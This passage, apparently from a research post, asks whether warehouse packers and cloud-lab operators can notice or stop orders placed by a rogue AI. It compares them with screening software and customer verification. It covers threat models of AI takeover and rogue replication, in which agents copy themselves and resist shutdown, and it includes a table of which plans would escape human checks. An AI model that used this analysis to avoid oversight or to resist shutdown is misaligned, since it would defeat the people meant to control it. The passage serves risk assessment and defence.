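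A skeptic would go further and say the check was never worth much. The warehouse timings and the attention experiments both support this for workers who only handle objects. The false-alarm figures also make it doubtful that a company would act on the little these workers did notice.

A weak check can still be valuable if the other checks are also weak. Suppose software stops 30 percent of malicious projects and staff independently stop 10 percent. Together they stop 37 percent. If the software stopped 90 percent, the same staff would raise the total only to 91 percent. Staff therefore add more protection at the services that exist now than they would at a service with excellent screening. They may also discourage some attempts. If one discovered order would lead investigators to the whole operation, a rogue AI might avoid a plan with a 10 percent chance of discovery. This depends on how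 much the AI has to lose, and a system with many copies in different places may have little to lose.

The number of touches grows with the size of the project, though both views also treat it as fixed for a given order. Brockmann and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud lab for military-scale production of chemical or biological agents without being detected. They think misuse would probably stay within development and testing. They do not credit staff in particular with the detection, but large quantities require more materials, handling and shipments, which give people more to question.

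### Software that sees the whole order

A packer sees one box for half a minute, while software could compare the order with the customer's other purchases, claimed business and stated purpose. Packers can also get bored and stop looking closely when bad orders are rare, and software doesn't have that problem. If the aim is to catch suspicious customers, replacing packers with machines and spending some of the savings on screening might make a service safer.

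In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* recommended that cloud labs screen customers and experiments, control access to substances, and secure their networks. It pointed out that scientists have to tell a traditional contract laboratory which experiments they want, whereas a cloud lab may not know what it is running. Transcriptic, an early provider, asked new customers for a name, an email address, some details about their organization and a means of payment, and it shipped only to commercial addresses. Screening experiments would cost money and reduce the privacy that customers liked.

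The usual model is the gene synthesis industry, which makes DNA to order. A consortium of these companies introduced measures against misuse in 2009, and the US health department issued recommendations in 2010 on checking both the customer and the sequence, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND proposal for a similar consortium of cloud labs, along with "know your customer" checks like those that banks perform. A consortium might let one provider warn the others about a customer it had refused, which an operator or packer has no way to do. But most of the program in the Bulletin's article is still a recommendation seven years later, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that screening at the point where a digital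 design becomes physical work is still largely voluntary.

Some developers are trying to screen whole experiments. Mathew's *OmnyraCloud* describes a prototype in which a language model examines a protocol in five stages. The rationale is that an experiment can be harmful even when each of its steps is harmless, and that a check on DNA sequences finds nothing if the customer hasn't ordered any DNA. A human operator who handles only one step can miss the harm for the same reason as software that checks one step at a time.

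Gault built a similar tool at a hackathon in April 2026. It checks a protocol for suspicious steps and missing information, assigns a threat level and queues doubtful cases for human review. It came with eight example protocols and ten fixed checks, which is enough to demonstrate the idea but not to show how well it would work on a real lab's orders. Gault intended it for early sorting and left the final judgment to people. A service that adopted it could rely less on its operators' attention but would need reviewers who understand biology.

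Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that content filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a related problem with DNA screening, which has relied heavily on resemblance to known hazards. Feldman and colleagues propose a three-tier system of customer verification, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, for AI tools that help design proteins and other biological molecules.

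Customer verification is especially suited to catching a rogue AI, because a proper check requires a responsible person or organization, which a rogue AI lacks. But the check is only as good as the proof of identity it accepts, and Brockmann and colleagues doubt that the limited screening they found would deter a motivated customer who can hide their identity.

The strongest objection to replacing people with software is that a program makes the same mistake every time. Two hundred orders screened by one program get something close to a single check, like the 25,000 parts in Malaysia. If every provider in a consortium used the same program, they would all miss the same things. A person who finds the customer's emails odd may be poor at detecting problems on average and still catch something the program was bound to miss.

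Software has the false-alarm problem too. If it flagged an assumed 80 percent of bad orders, ten times the share that staff flag, and still flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary ones, about one flag in 126 would be right. That would be a large improvement, but someone would still have to review the flagged orders, most of them from innocent customers.

The software also has no information beyond its records. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend checking an AI agent's high-consequence actions against measurements that the agent does not control, because an agent can reason soundly from false information. In a laboratory, these measurements could come from an instrument that tests a sample or a technician who looks at it.

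Screening software could probably be better than packers and operators at detecting most of what they might notice by chance. The greater risk is that companies will automate the handling without adopting the screening, because robots save money immediately, while screening costs money and turns away some customers.

### Staff who can stop the work

Workers may be more useful for stopping orders than for noticing dangerous ones. Once Con-way's staff and the police were worried about Aldawsari's parcel, keeping it from him was easy. A packer who has been told to hold everything for a certain account doesn't need to recognize a dangerous object. If the warning arrives in time and the packer follows it, the chance of stopping the order rises from perhaps 2 percent to nearly 100 percent.

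Many workers who see different things are more likely to notice a strange order by chance. After a warning, one worker is enough to stop an order if it can't leave without that person's help. Going from 200 human touches to five would therefore barely weaken the ability to stop an order after a warning, but removing the last five would eliminate it.

How quickly staff can stop a rogue AI's work by refusing to help depends on how long the service can run without them. If they refuse to refill a lab that can run unassisted for two days, it soon stops, but a lab that can run for a month might finish the experiment first.

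Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, make a similar argument about political power. People who want to seize a country have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need them. A reader commenting on the paper added that the group would then have to trust its AI systems and could not easily use people to control them, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

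An AI that needs people to do physical work is vulnerable to their refusal, as a coup leader is to soldiers who refuse orders. But soldiers ordered to occupy a parliament know what is going on, while an operator loading a plate does not and needs a warning from someone else. A coup also requires many people to cooperate at the same time, whereas a commercial order needs only a few, and if they refuse it, there may be another supplier.

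*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human labor and thought. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, companies and governments would have less need to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have through their labor and thought is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence."

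Workers in cloud labs and warehouses are a small example of the same kind of protection, which exists only because businesses need people for other work. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a different risk from rogue AI. They argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power and every system followed its designers' intentions. In their account, workers' influence also comes mainly from wages, spending and the ability to strike, and much less from noticing strange orders. If a warehouse kept one packer in 20, the remaining packers could still stop a parcel, but they would have lost most of their bargaining power.

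They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that give it up. A print farm is therefore unlikely to keep paying packers as a precaution once its competitors have replaced theirs. If human staff are worth keeping as a check on rogue AI, a law or an industry-wide agreement would probably have to require it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate how people would respond. He objects that their feedback loops all make matters worse, and that they describe a society sliding toward catastrophe with little opposition. He expects people to organize, come into conflict and react to what they think AI will do, sometimes before it acts. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public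 opinion. In warehouses, opposition to automation would more likely be about jobs than about rogue AI, but it would still keep people working there.

Software can stop an order faster than staff can, because a hold in the ordering system reaches every warehouse at once and no packer has to read a notice. A software hold is the better safeguard as long as the company controls its own software. If a rogue AI had gained access to that software, or if the software failed, a worker who could hold back the parcel would be a useful backup. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call for reliable human override in networked laboratories, combined with screening and audits. Given how persuasive AI systems have become, one could also talk staff out of a refusal, so a standing instruction to hold an order would be safer than leaving the decision to each worker.

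### Which plans need ordered work

Many of the plans researchers attribute to rogue AI would not involve a print farm, a warehouse or a cloud lab. In 2024, METR described a threat model it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire money and computing power, run more copies of themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. Nearly all of this happens online. The agents depend on people who build and repair data centers, but those people already do that work for other customers. Some agents might not need their own copy of a model, because they could pay for access to a commercial one.

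The table is a rough classification based on the work each kind of plan requires. It is not a forecast of what a rogue AI would do.

| Plan | Physical work it would have to order | Scale | What service staff could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself and earning money online | Little or none while it rents computing power | No orders, or very few | Almost nothing |
| Hacking, fraud or political persuasion | Usually none | No orders, or very few | Almost nothing |
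| Making a few pieces of equipment | Parts, assembly and delivery | A few orders to dozens | Perhaps notice an odd buyer, or stop an order after a warning |
| Developing a biological or chemical weapon | Materials and repeated experiments | Probably many steps, and far more for production | Question the purpose, or stop the work |
| Replacing human industry | Factories, power plants and repairs | Thousands to millions of people | Refuse to cooperate |

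For the first two rows, it makes no difference how many packers Amazon has. Banks, computing providers and security teams would have a much better chance than packers of noticing the AI. A population of rogue agents might later try to acquire its own chips, which somebody would have to deliver and install, but that could come after years of activity involving no warehouse workers.

A plan that required making only a few pieces of equipment would give staff few chances to stop it. At five touches, the modeled chance of stopping the plan is 10 percent or less in every column. Automation would therefore remove little protection in absolute terms, and verifying the customer would probably help more than adding handlers.

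Human involvement could matter most for biological and chemical weapons, because the laboratory work is still difficult. Chan and colleagues review evidence that AI helps people much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. In one set of experiments on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI assistance were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in a randomized laboratory study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and Chan and colleagues also cite an argument that the hands-on skill barrier is overstated.

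An AI system that can plan experiments but not run them would have a reason to use a cloud lab. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI system had yet made a truly new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. The most independent reasoning systems they reviewed still relied on people to run the physical experiments. Brockmann and colleagues write that customers need laboratory experience to define a cloud-lab experiment well and foresee where it may fail. A capable AI may be able to supply more of that knowledge than AI could in 2025, but it would still need a lab to run the experiment.

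Even so, the lab would cover only part of such a plan. Brockmann and colleagues list obtaining critical materials, producing enough of an agent and spreading it effectively as separate obstacles. Each gives somebody another chance to intervene, often at a supplier or agency unconnected to the cloud lab. Anyone judging the danger should therefore not rely entirely on whether an operator in Texas would question a plate.

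Robots could eventually let a rogue AI act in the physical world without using commercial services. RAND warns that combining very capable AI with robots that move easily and handle objects well could create serious weaknesses across society, although it expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings.

An AI would need far more than ordered parts and experiments to replace human industry altogether. Whether it needed thousands of human helpers, as Cotra suggested, or tens of millions, which is Lee's figure, a packer noticing something odd about a box would hardly matter. Most of the helpers would know whom they were working for, and the outcome would depend on how many refused.
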